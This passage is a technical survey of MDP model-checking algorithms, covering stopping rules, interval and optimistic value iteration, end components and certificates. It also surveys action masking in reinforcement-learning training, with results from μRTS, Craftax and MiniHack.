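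The underlying equations are short but harder to solve reliably than they look. For years, model checkers used a stopping rule that could leave the result arbitrarily wrong, as Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues explain in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*. When the result is a failure probability, this error makes a system look safer than it is.

### From a model to an answer

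Both programs read models in the PRISM language. This example describes an agent that fails with probability 0.001 in each step, reaches its goal with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays where it is:

```
mdp
module slow
  s : [0..2] init 0;    // 0 = undecided, 1 = failure, 2 = goal
  [try]  s=0 -> 0.001:(s'=1) + 0.001:(s'=2) + 0.998:(s'=0);
  [stop] s>0 -> true;
endmodule
label "failure" = s=1;
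```

The square brackets contain the name of an action. The action is applicable in states that satisfy the condition before the arrow, and the part after the arrow lists its outcomes with their probabilities. The query `Pmax=? [ F "failure" ]` returns $V_{\max}$ for the initial state, and `Pmin=?` returns $V_{\min}$. Here the two are equal because the agent never has a choice.

Storm builds all the reachable states and transitions, simplifies the model, and then solves a system of equations. In the orchard game, Volk and colleagues remove 95% of the states by merging those that behave identically. They also store the game's 44,954 transitions as a decision diagram, a compressed graph with only 946 nodes. Diagrams of this kind grew too large for memory in the planning benchmarks, so their usefulness depends heavily on the model.

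Storm can also return an optimal policy and build the Markov chain it induces. Volk and colleagues use this to find that the policy with the best chance of winning the game picks all the cherries with probability 0.77, while a policy that aims only for the cherries achieves 0.91. An analyst can examine any other policy the same way, as long as the induced chain fits into memory.

### The equations

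Failure states have the value 1, and goal states, where runs end, have the value 0. For every other state,

$$V_{\max}(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \; \sum_{s' \in S} P(s,a)(s') \, V_{\max}(s'),$$

where $P(s,a)(s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The equation for $V_{\min}$ has a minimum in place of the maximum. Both resemble the backup for nondeterministic planning, but they average over an action's outcomes instead of taking the worst one.

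These equations, too, can have several solutions. In the corridor, the minimum has to satisfy

$$V(A) = \min\{V(B), V(A)\}, \qquad V(B) = \min\{0.1, V(A)\}.$$

If A and B have the same value, any value from 0 to 0.1 solves the equations with minima, and any value from 0.1 to 1 solves them with maxima. The correct answers are the smallest solutions, 0 for the minima and 0.1 for the maxima. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, state the general theorem that the failure probabilities are always the least solution. The larger solutions are circular, as in nondeterministic planning.

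Reinforcement learning usually avoids this difficulty by discounting, or multiplying future rewards by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. Every update then shrinks the remaining error by at least that factor, and only one solution exists. A failure probability is not discounted, because a crash after a thousand steps counts as much as an immediate one. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute the difficulty of knowing when to stop the calculation to this lack of discounting.

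### Why one fixed action per state is enough

$V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are defined over all policies, including those that use randomness or depend on the whole run so far, but some memoryless deterministic policy always achieves each optimum. What can happen after a visit to a state depends only on that state and on later choices, so an action that is best on one visit is best on every visit. Choosing at random between actions gives a weighted average of their values, which can't be better than the best of them. A finite MDP has finitely many memoryless deterministic policies (the corridor has four), so a program can in principle compare them all.

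Once the minimum values $V_{\min}$ are known, choosing any action that attains the minimum in each state gives a safest policy. $V_{\min}$ satisfies the equations of the Markov chain that this policy induces. The chain's failure probabilities are the least solution of those equations, so they cannot be higher than $V_{\min}$.

The same method does not always find a policy that achieves the maximum probability of failure. In A, *advance* and *retreat* both have value 0.1, but a policy that always retreats never fails. To find a policy that achieves the maximum, the program must choose, from the actions with the highest value, those that bring the agent closer to failure.

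Memory is still necessary for other purposes, such as crossing the ledge exactly half the time. It can also be necessary when there is a deadline, because the best action may depend on how many steps remain.

### Three ways to solve the equations

*Value iteration* assigns 1 to the failure states and 0 to all others, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation to every state. After $k$ rounds, the values are the lowest or highest probabilities of failing within $k$ steps. They rise towards the correct probabilities but may never reach them exactly.

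*Policy iteration* starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its failure probabilities by solving the linear equations of the induced chain. It then switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats both steps until no action improves. To find the maximum in the corridor, it might proceed like this:

| Round | Action in A | Action in B | Failure probability from A | Failure probability from B |
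|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | retreat | retreat | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | retreat | advance | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | advance | advance | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After the third round, no switch raises a value, so the method stops with the exact answer.

*Linear programming* hands the whole problem to a general optimisation program. For the maximum, it has one variable $x_s$ per state and one constraint per applicable action:

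$$\text{minimise } \sum_{s} x_s \quad \text{such that} \quad x_s \ge \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s') \, x_{s'} \quad \text{for all } a \in A(s),$$

with $x_s = 1$ in failure states, $x_s = 0$ in goal states and all variables between 0 and 1. The constraints prevent any value from being too low, and the minimisation removes everything above the least solution. For the minimum failure probability, the program maximises the sum and reverses the inequalities.

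Linear programming is the only one of the three methods with a known polynomial bound on its running time. Value iteration and policy iteration can take exponentially many steps. Model checkers still use value iteration most often because it is fast and can handle large models, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021).

### A stopping rule that stops too early

Since value iteration never quite finishes, the program needs a stopping rule. Traditionally, it stops once every value changes by less than a chosen tolerance in one round.

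For the agent in the PRISM example, with a tolerance of 0.001, the first round raises the estimated failure probability from 0 to 0.001, and the second raises it to 0.001998. The second change is 0.000998, which is below the tolerance, so the program stops and reports about 0.002. The correct answer is 0.5, because the agent eventually either fails or reaches the goal, and both are equally likely. A user with a risk limit of 0.01 would therefore wrongly approve the agent.

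A small change shows only that the values are moving slowly. After $k$ rounds, the value in this example is

$$x_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.998^k\right),$$

and the remaining error is always 499 times the last change. A tolerance of $10^{-6}$ gives 0.4995 after about 3,450 rounds, which is good enough for most purposes. But no tolerance is safe for all models, since the chance of leaving the undecided state could be a thousand times smaller.

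In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm on a small MDP with a correct answer of 0.75. At a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, both programs returned 0.7248.

Hartmanns and colleagues constructed an MDP for which standard value iteration also chooses the wrong actions. From the start, the agent enters one of two chains of states at random. It can move along the chain one state at a time, with a 50% risk of returning to the start at each move, or jump directly to a final state, which is good or bad with equal probability. If the bad state counts as a failure, the highest failure probability is 2/3 and the lowest is 1/3, and the agent achieves both mostly by moving one state at a time. With chains of length 20, standard value iteration in Storm and in another model checker, mcsta, returned 0.500 for the highest probability and 0.247 for the lowest. Jumping changes the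 values immediately, whereas moving one state at a time changes them only many rounds later, by amounts smaller than the tolerance.

Value iteration needs no stopping rule when only failures before a deadline count. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) computes the lowest probability of failure within $h$ steps, which takes exactly $h$ rounds. However, this probability leaves out failures after step $h$. The agent in the PRISM example fails within 100 steps with probability 0.09, but that figure is of little use for judging a system that runs for weeks.

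### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration, which Quatmann and Katoen credit to Haddad and Monmege, runs value iteration twice. One run starts from 0 and produces lower bounds, and the other starts from 1 and produces upper bounds. When the bounds are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, their midpoint is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct answer.

In the PRISM example, the bounds after two rounds are 0.002 and 0.998, so a user can see that they barely narrow down the probability. They come within 0.002 of each other after 3,105 rounds, with a midpoint of 0.5. A user who only wants to check whether the probability is within a risk limit can stop earlier, once the upper bound falls to the limit or the lower bound exceeds it.

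The guarantee can require a lot of computation. On the MDP for which PRISM and Storm had returned 0.7248, interval iteration gave the right answer in both programs but took roughly 300,000 rounds.

### Why upper bounds stall in end components

In some models the upper bounds never reach the correct answer at all. The reason is end components. An end component is a set of states in which an agent can stay for ever, using actions that never leave the set and allow it to get from any of these states to any other. The corridor and the ledge form one, because the agent can advance from A to B and retreat from B to A indefinitely. Starting from 1, their upper bounds develop as follows:

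| Round | Maximum, A | Maximum, B | Minimum, A | Minimum, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The bound on the maximum stays at 1, although the true maximum is 0.1. In B, *retreat* has the value 1 because A has the value 1, and in A, *advance* has the value 1 because B has the value 1. The bound on the minimum falls to 0.1 and stays there, although the true minimum is 0. In both cases, the iteration from above has found the largest solution of the equations instead of the smallest.

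The minimum is easier to fix. An agent in an end component without failure states can avoid failure by staying there, so every state in the component has a minimum of 0. The states with a minimum of 0 are the safe states of the previous section, so the program can find them all by the same backward propagation before it does any arithmetic. In the corridor, they include both A and B. In general, once the program has set these values to 0, the remaining states contain no end components and the equations for the minimum have only one solution.

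For the maximum probability of failure, the states with value 0 are those from which no path leads to failure. Finding them does not help in the corridor, because the agent can reach the drop from both A and B. The program must therefore collapse the end component by replacing A and B with a single state and keeping only the actions that lead out of the component. The only such action is advancing from the ledge. The upper bound then falls to 0.1 in the next round.

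Collapsing the component does not change the maximum probability of failure. An agent can get from any state in the component to any other with certainty, so all of them have the same maximum. Collapsing removes the option of staying in the component forever, but staying could not have led to failure.

Policy iteration and linear programming can produce the same error in the minimum. If policy iteration starts with the policy that always advances, both states have the value 0.1. Every alternative action also has the value 0.1, so the method finds no improvement and stops. The linear program maximises $x_A + x_B$ under the constraints $x_A \le x_B$, $x_B \le 0.1$ and $x_B \le x_A$, which also gives 0.1. Both methods return the correct value of 0 if the model checker finds the safe states first.

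### Getting good bounds sooner

For a Markov chain, Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration computes, for each state $s$, the probability $x_k(s)$ of failing within $k$ steps and the probability $y_k(s)$ that the run is still undecided after $k$ steps. A run is undecided if it has reached neither a failure state nor a state from which failure is impossible. This method avoids waiting for an upper bound to descend from 1.

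Let $u$ be the highest failure probability of any undecided state, and $m$ a state that has it. A run from $m$ either fails within $k$ steps or is then in some undecided state, from which it fails with probability at most $u$. Therefore

$$u \le x_k(m) + y_k(m)\,u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u \le \frac{x_k(m)}{1 - y_k(m)} \le \max_{s} \frac{x_k(s)}{1 - y_k(s)}.$$

The smallest of these fractions is a lower bound by the same argument. In the PRISM example, $x_1 = 0.001$ and $y_1 = 0.998$, so after one round both bounds are $0.001/0.002 = 0.5$. Interval iteration needed thousands of rounds to get close to 0.5.

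MDPs need an extra precaution, because the best actions for $k$ steps may not be the best in the long run. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the formula alone would give an upper bound of 0.29 after two rounds, which is below the correct maximum of 0.5. Their algorithm records how low the bound can go before a different action becomes better, and does not lower it past that point. In this example, it keeps the bound at 0.75.

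Optimistic value iteration, by Hartmanns and Kaminski, guesses an upper bound and then tests it. It runs ordinary value iteration until the values change little, then guesses slightly higher values. If another round raises none of them, the guess is a valid upper bound. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps iterating and guesses again. In the PRISM example, a guess $u$ passes if $0.001 + 0.998u \le u$, which holds exactly when $u$ is at least 0.5. A guess of 0.003, just above the misleading early result, fails the test because the next round raises it to about 0.004.

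### Speed and wrong answers in practice

Hartmanns and colleagues compared these methods on 80 problems, 35 about reachability and 45 about expected rewards, such as the expected time to finish a task. They allowed 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory per problem, and counted a result as wrong if it differed from a reference value by more than 0.1%.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
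| Standard value iteration (Storm) | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Interval iteration (Storm) | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration (Storm) | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Policy iteration with exact fractions (Storm) | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi (Storm) | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming with HiGHS (mcsta) | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Linear programming with exact fractions, Z3 (Storm) | 1 | 0 | 79 |

Standard value iteration was the fastest, but its sound variants solved more problems correctly. Linear programming did poorly despite its theoretical advantage, even with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. The comparison is somewhat unfair to linear programming, because the policy-iteration runs split the model into smaller parts and the linear-programming runs did not. Such optimisations helped linear programming too, but it almost always remained slower than value iteration.

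The ranking changed on a separate set of 200 models from a system that monitors risk during operation. These models have many transitions back to the initial state, like the earlier chains on which value iteration went wrong. Value iteration gave many wrong answers here too, and policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better. This matters for safety work because a system that repeatedly returns to its starting point and takes a small risk each time has the same structure.

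There was no clear winner among the sound variants of value iteration. Quatmann and Katoen had measured an average speed-up of about 20% over interval iteration in 2018, on 130 combinations of models and properties. Hartmanns and colleagues found that switching from Storm to mcsta could matter as much as changing the algorithm. They suggest that the earlier advantage may have come from an inefficient implementation of interval iteration or the choice of test problems. They recommend optimistic value iteration as a default, and trying a few other configurations when a model takes too long.

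A sound algorithm can still give wrong answers if its implementation has bugs. In mcsta, sound value iteration gave 13 wrong answers and interval iteration gave 12. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute these errors at least partly to bugs in the code that collapses end components.

Rounding is another source of errors. Policy iteration and linear programming are exact in theory, but most implementations use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. On the two-chain example, Storm's policy iteration was correct only up to length 20 and Gurobi up to length 18. On longer chains, both returned about 1/2 for both the minimum and the maximum. Stricter settings let Gurobi handle chains of length 28, but it still failed at some length under each setting.

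Hartmanns and colleagues also prove that policy iteration can magnify small errors. If it computes each policy's values only to within $\varepsilon$, it can miss a better action and stop at a policy whose value is far more than $\varepsilon$ from the optimum.

### Certificates

A user who doesn't want to rely on the model checker being correct can ask for a certificate, a set of numbers that a much simpler program can check. Chatterjee and colleagues developed certificates for upper and lower bounds on failure probabilities.

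To verify an upper bound, the checker takes one number $x(s)$ per state, with 1 in the failure states, and applies the right-hand side of the equation once. If this raises none of the numbers, all of them are valid upper bounds. Optimistic value iteration applies the same test to its guesses. The test works because the failure probabilities are the least solution of the equation, and end components do not invalidate it. In the corridor, the value 0.1 for both A and B passes the test for the maximum, which proves that no policy fails with a probability above 0.1.

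A lower bound is harder to certify because a false one can pass the test that one round lowers none of the numbers. In the corridor, for example, the false claim that the maximum is 1 in both A and B passes. The certificate therefore also includes each state's distance to failure, counting only actions that sustain the claimed value. For the correct claim of 0.1, the distance is 1 from the ledge and 2 from the corridor. For the false claim of 1, *advance* in B does not count because its value is only 0.1. The remaining actions never lead to the drop, so no finite distance exists and the checker rejects the claim.

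An upper bound, the easier kind, is often enough for a safety argument because it can show that a failure probability stays within a risk limit. A lower bound is needed to prove that the probability exceeds the limit, for example that no policy is safe enough.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that their checking method is correct, and generated a checker from the proof. The checker calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors. Storm can still use floating-point numbers to find certificates, but rounding then makes many of them invalid. Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up reduces this problem, as does moving each value only part of the way to its new value in each iteration.

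Exact policy iteration and the best variant of interval iteration certified the results of 396 out of 447 problems. Exact policy iteration usually took less than twice as long with a certificate as without one, and interval iteration usually took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than ten million usually exceeded the 15-minute time limit.

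The certificates also helped Chatterjee and colleagues find bugs in their additions to Storm. However, the checker starts from the list of states and transitions. Storm's translation of a PRISM file into that list is not verified, so a mistake in the translation would produce a valid certificate for the wrong model.

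## Masking inapplicable actions during training: a strategy game and Craftax

A model checker analyses an existing policy. If the policy is a neural network, its designers have usually applied the mask during training too, where it affects both what the agent does and what the network learns.

By 2020, agents for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 relied on masks, but their developers described the technique in only a few sentences and didn't justify it theoretically. Huang and Ontañón gave a theoretical justification, then measured how much masks help in a small strategy game.

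### The gradient under a mask

After each batch of runs, a policy-gradient method changes the network's parameters $\theta$ to make successful actions more likely. It estimates the direction of the change with

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where the return $G_t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow action $a_t$. The formula holds if $\pi_\theta$ is differentiable and is the policy that actually chose the actions. A mask seems to break the second requirement, since a program outside the network interferes with the choice.

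Huang and Ontañón resolve this by treating the mask as part of the policy. In a given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked softmax is a differentiable policy and the formula applies to it. The program only has to use the masked probabilities both for sampling and in the formula.

The ledge B from the corridor example shows what this does to the scores. The derivative of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ with respect to the score of an action $b$ is $1 - \pi(b \mid s)$ if $b$ is the chosen action and $-\pi(b \mid s)$ otherwise. For a masked action it is 0. If the agent has just chosen *advance*, the values are:

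| | jump | advance | retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Gradient without a mask | -0.77 | 0.83 | -0.06 |
| Probability with *jump* masked | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Gradient with *jump* masked | 0 | 0.27 | -0.27 |

The update multiplies these gradients by the return. After a successful crossing with a return of 1, the unmasked update lowers the score of *jump* and raises that of *advance*. The masked update shifts probability from *retreat* to *advance*. With masking, the gradient on the score of *jump* is zero whichever action the agent takes in B, so that score can remain the highest in B throughout training.

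### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masking invalid actions with penalizing them in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent commands a worker and a base, and earns one point for each resource it harvests and another for each one it brings back.

An action in this game has eight components, including the map square of the unit to command, the type of action and the direction. Usually only two squares contain a unit the agent can command, so a random choice of square is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only 0.35% on a 24×24 map. The mask covered the choice of unit and attack target, so the agent could still pick an impossible direction.

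They trained the agents for 500,000 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. The table shows average returns over four training runs. For penalties, it shows only the best result from the four sizes they tried (0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1).

| Map | Best penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
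| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

Penalties failed on the larger maps because an agent can learn to harvest only after it has harvested something by chance. On the 10×10 map, the masked agents took about 250 steps to get this first reward, while the penalised agents took between 8,000 and 17,000. The penalties trained most agents to choose very few invalid units, but those agents collected almost nothing. Without any penalty, agents on the 24×24 map chose an invalid unit in nearly all of the 200 steps of a game.

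In *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with twice as many training steps. A penalty of 0.01 now brought the return above 30 on the 10×10 map too, but still failed on the two largest maps. Longer training can evidently make up for a missing mask when valid actions are not too rare.

The two studies' results differ more sharply when the mask is removed after training. Huang and Ontañón's agents kept between 43% and 84% of their return, although on the largest map they chose an invalid unit 150 times per game. In the later experiments, agents trained with the same kind of masking earned a little on the smallest map and nothing on the others. Both results are consistent with the zero gradient, because training never directly corrects an action's score in states where the mask forbids it. The score therefore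 depends on the network's initial parameters and on what the network learned in other states.

### How unmasked training suppresses valid actions

Zabounidis and colleagues identify another problem with unmasked training, besides the lack of early rewards, in Craftax, a survival game with nine floors and 43 actions. The action *descend* works only on a ladder, and only after the agent has killed eight monsters on that floor. Otherwise it does nothing. An unmasked agent tries it in many places where it fails, and training lowers its score there. Because the same network computes the scores for all states, the score of *descend* on ladders also falls, before the agent has ever stood on one.

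They prove this for a network in which only the last layer learns. Each state has a fixed list of features $\phi(s)$, each action has a list of weights $w_a$, and the score is their product, $z(s,a) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$. Let $A(s,a)$ be the advantage of an action, which is how much better its expected return is than the policy's average in that state. With learning rate $\eta$, an average training step changes the weights by

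$$\Delta w_a = \eta \, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\, \phi(s)\big],$$

where the expectation covers only the states that the agent visits. The score in an unvisited state $s^*$ nevertheless changes, by $\phi(s^*)^\top \Delta w_a$. It falls under two conditions:

- **Dominance:** in every visited state, the invalid action $a$ is worse than the best valid action by some margin.
- **Alignment:** the features of $s^*$ resemble those of the visited states, in the sense that $\phi(s^*)^\top \mathbb{E}_s[c(s)\phi(s)] > 0$ with $c(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,|A(s,a)|$.

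Let $\kappa_\tau$ be the amount by which the score falls in training step $\tau$, and $K_T$ the sum of these amounts over $T$ steps. If all $n$ actions start with equal probability, then

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

In the proof, the changes to the $n$ scores in a state always add up to zero, so the average score stays the same. The softmax denominator therefore cannot fall below its initial value, while the numerator for $a$ shrinks by the factor $e^{-K_T}$.

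This argument requires the invalid action to have a negative advantage. Dominance doesn't guarantee that, because an action can be worse than the best alternative and still better than average. Suppose the invalid action does nothing and is worth 0, while one valid action is worth 1 and another is worth -10. If the agent chooses each with probability 1/3, the average is -3 and the invalid action has an advantage of +3, so training makes it more likely. The theorem therefore has to assume that invalid actions are worse than average, which is plausible when the other actions are mostly harmless, but not when many are dangerous.

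The bound is also exponential in $K_T$ rather than in the number of training steps. Each $\kappa_\tau$ is proportional to the probability of the action in the visited states, so the suppression slows down as that probability falls. With one useful action, one invalid action and identical features everywhere, the invalid action's probability eventually falls only as $1/T$.

### Suppression in deep networks

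The theorem does not cover features that change during training, as they do in a deep network, so Zabounidis and colleagues measured the effect directly. In Craftax, the probability of *descend* in states where it was valid started at 1/43, or 0.023, and dropped below 0.0001 within 50 million steps of unmasked training. In a MiniHack task where an agent with 11 actions walks through five rooms to reach a staircase, the probability of *open door* next to a closed door also fell, from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

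Alignment is easy to satisfy in practice. In their largest network, the units in the last hidden layer never output negative values, so the product $\phi(s^*)^\top \phi(s)$ is positive unless the two states have no active unit in common. They also measured correlations between 0.4 and 0.8 between the features of states where an action is valid and those of states where it is not. A positive correlation shows that updates carry over from one state to another, but not how close the bound is to the actual probability, so it does not confirm their claim that the bound is tight.

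An additional experiment supports the mechanism more directly. In it, an unmasked agent also learned to predict which actions were valid. The agent suppressed *descend* at first, but after 125 to 150 million steps, the correlation fell from about 0.75 to 0.3 and the probability of *descend* rose above 0.1 again. The agent may also have reached more ladders by then, which would have helped even if the correlation had not fallen.

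Suppression lowered the final return only modestly. The probability of *descend* stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million steps, but the training run lasted a billion. At the end, the largest network had a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. On Craftax-Classic, a smaller version of the game with 17 actions, the unmasked agent did slightly better, with 19.2 against 18.9. In these experiments, suppression mainly slowed training. In the MiniHack task, the largest network needed 84% of its training to reach the full return without a mask, and 63% with one.

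### Entropy regularization

Policy-gradient methods often add a bonus for keeping the choice of action random, called entropy regularization. The bonus is $\beta$ times the entropy $H$ of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. In a visited state, the expected change in the score of an action becomes proportional to

$$\pi(a \mid s)\,\big[A(s,a) - \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) - \beta H\big].$$

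As the action becomes less likely, $-\beta \log \pi(a \mid s)$ grows until it cancels the negative advantage, at a probability of $e^{-|A|/\beta - H}$. With an advantage of -0.05 and an entropy of 1, the probability settles at 0.0025 for $\beta = 0.01$, but at about $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for $\beta = 0.002$. Zabounidis and colleagues used both values, the smaller one for their largest network. A larger $\beta$ keeps rare actions available but makes the agent waste more steps on useless ones, a trade-off that masking avoids.

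Zabounidis and colleagues also derive a lower bound of $e^{-R/\beta}$ on the eventual probability in the unvisited state, where $R$ is the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With their settings and a largest reward of 1, the bound is $e^{-10{,}000}$ for the smaller networks and $e^{-500{,}000}$ for the largest, which is too small to offer any protection. The proof also has a gap, because it applies the bonus in $s^*$, which the agent has not visited, so the bonus there contributes nothing to the gradient. Entropy regularization can help *descend* on the ladder only indirectly, by limiting how far its score falls elsewhere.

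### Learning to predict the mask

Masking prevents suppression, but the agent still needs the mask after training. A simulator can compute exactly which actions are valid, though a physical robot may have no way to get this information. Zabounidis and colleagues propose feasibility classification, which trains the network to predict the mask. They add one small classifier per action to the layers that compute the features. During training, the true mask restricts the agent's actions and provides the labels for the classifiers. Afterwards, the agent can use the predicted mask, which permits every action whose predicted probability of being valid is above 0.5.

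If the classifier wrongly forbids an action that the agent would never choose, the agent's behavior doesn't change. The training loss therefore gives more weight to errors that would change the policy more. For the largest network, this weighting raised the return under predicted masks from 21.2 with a standard loss to 43.2.

The next table gives the returns in Craftax, where the maximum is 226.

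| Network | Trained without a mask | Trained with a mask: true mask / none | Mask and classifier: true mask / predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 / -0.9 | 28.7 / 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 / -0.9 | 38.1 / 36.4 |
| Transformer hybrid (largest) | 43.9 | 45.6 / -0.9 | 48.8 / 43.2 |

An agent trained with ordinary masking scores -0.9 when its mask is removed, meaning it loses nine health points and achieves nothing. The classifier prevents this collapse. It also lowers the correlation between the features of valid and invalid states from about 0.8 to 0.4.

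The agent with the classifier achieves a return of 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the predicted one, a drop of 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of 2% because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the return of the agent that never had a mask. For the largest network, a designer who expects to have no mask after training would therefore have done equally well by training without one. The classifier does produce an explicit list of the actions it predicts are valid, which people can inspect and correct.

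The classifiers labeled actions correctly 99% of the time, so with 43 actions they averaged 0.43 wrong labels per state. In Craftax, the mask also forbids steps into lava, so a wrong label can be fatal. A predicted mask therefore cannot support a safety guarantee by itself.

### Training the scores themselves

Other methods are meant to train the network itself to give invalid actions low scores. The simplest, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking, samples actions from the masked policy but computes the gradient from the unmasked probabilities. In their experiments, it reached returns between 38.5 and 59.6 with the mask applied, though each update changed the policy much more than usual.

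Hou and colleagues prove that the naive gradient differs from the masked one by a term that acts on the probabilities of invalid actions. They conclude that the naive gradient improves the masked policy and trains the network to avoid invalid actions at the same time. But the term is proportional to the advantage of the chosen action, so it can raise or lower those probabilities. On the ledge, each sample changes the score of *jump* by -0.77 times the advantage, so the score falls after a good choice and rises after a bad one. The advantages of the masked policy average to zero in every state, so these changes cancel out on average and leave only noise, which fits the large policy changes in the earlier study. Agents trained with the naive gradient still kept a return of about 30 after the mask was removed. The theorem doesn't explain this success, which must come from errors in the estimated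 advantages or from other details of PPO.

Their off-policy method has a clearer mechanism. PPO multiplies each advantage by a ratio, normally the action's new probability divided by its probability when the agent chose it. If the ratio is already below about 0.8, PPO ignores samples with a negative advantage, because the action's probability has already fallen enough. The off-policy method divides the new *unmasked* probability by the old *masked* one. For *advance* on the ledge, this ratio starts at 0.17/0.73, or 0.23, so bad outcomes have no effect at first, while good outcomes raise the score of *advance* and lower that of *jump*. Of the three methods, this one achieved the best returns without a mask.

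It can also fail. *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing Modulation* (2026), a study of optical networks, describes how the ratio approaches zero and training becomes unstable as the unmasked policy puts less and less probability on valid actions. Its remedy includes an extra loss term that rewards probability on valid actions and a smaller weight for samples from states where that probability is low.

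Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, propose a similar term for assigning jobs to machines in a factory. They add the total probability of all invalid actions, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. They use this term for the factory's fixed rules, such as the order of operations within a job, because these are worth learning. For machine breakdowns they use an ordinary mask, because breakdowns are outside events and the agent gains nothing from learning to imitate the mask.

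This distinction is sensible, but their experiments do not test the loss term. They only compare masked with unmasked training, on a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines. When the unmasked agent chose an invalid action, the program replaced it with a random valid one. The masked agent learned more steadily and ended with a higher reward.

The loss term could also reintroduce suppression. It lowers the scores of invalid actions in visited states, and through shared features it also lowers the scores of the same actions in states where they are valid. A mask does not prevent this, because it does not change the scores of valid actions. Separate classifiers are less prone to this problem because their loss does not act directly on the action scores.

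### Masks in Q-learning

In Q-learning, where the scores $Q(s,a)$ are estimates of future reward, a mask applies in three places. Krasowski and colleagues describe them for deep Q-networks. When the agent explores, it picks a random permitted action, and when it exploits what it has learned, it takes the permitted action with the highest score. The mask also restricts the maximum in the learning target,

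$$r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,m(s',a')=1} Q(s',a'),$$

towards which training moves $Q(s,a)$ after a transition to $s'$ with reward $r$.

Programmers can easily forget to mask the target, because the program runs without it. Suppose the scores on the ledge are Q-values, and the agent moves there from the corridor with a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. The masked target is $0.9 \times 2.0 = 1.8$, based on *advance*. Without the mask, the target is $0.9 \times 3.5 = 3.15$, based on *jump*. The agent never tries *jump*, so no experience corrects its value, and the error spreads to the corridor and every state before it. The agent therefore learns to favor states where an impossible action has too high a value.

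An unmasked Q-learner does not have this problem, because it tries the impossible actions and learns their values. *Action Masking in the Taxi Environment*, a tutorial for the Gymnasium library of training environments, uses a taxi that can pick up a passenger only at the passenger's location. If a failed pick-up carries no penalty and leaves the taxi where it is, it only delays the reward by one step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the failed pick-up's correct value is 99% of the best action's value. The network must learn this small difference accurately in every state unless a mask excludes the impossible action.

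### The case against masking

The main objection to masks is that the network never learns which actions are invalid. In Craftax, the network trained with ordinary masking gave *descend* a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was impossible. These probabilities do no harm as long as the mask is correct and always available, but without the mask the agent has no other way to avoid invalid actions.

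Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, argue that masked training has a further drawback. They trained two agents to assign computing tasks from moving vehicles to servers along a road, where a server is a valid choice only if it has enough free capacity. Both agents had the same network and settings, but one was trained with a mask and the other with a penalty for invalid choices.

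The masked agent learned faster, levelling off after about 500,000 steps instead of 900,000, and reached a reward of about 280 instead of 240 to 250. The penalised agent chose invalid servers up to 65% of the time at first and about 3% of the time at the end of training.

They had trained both agents with two to five servers, and then tested them outside their training conditions. With up to six servers, the masked agent placed slightly more tasks. With seven or more, where the same total capacity was spread more thinly, its success rate dropped sharply and the penalised agent did better. The penalised agent also overtook the masked agent when they added vehicles.

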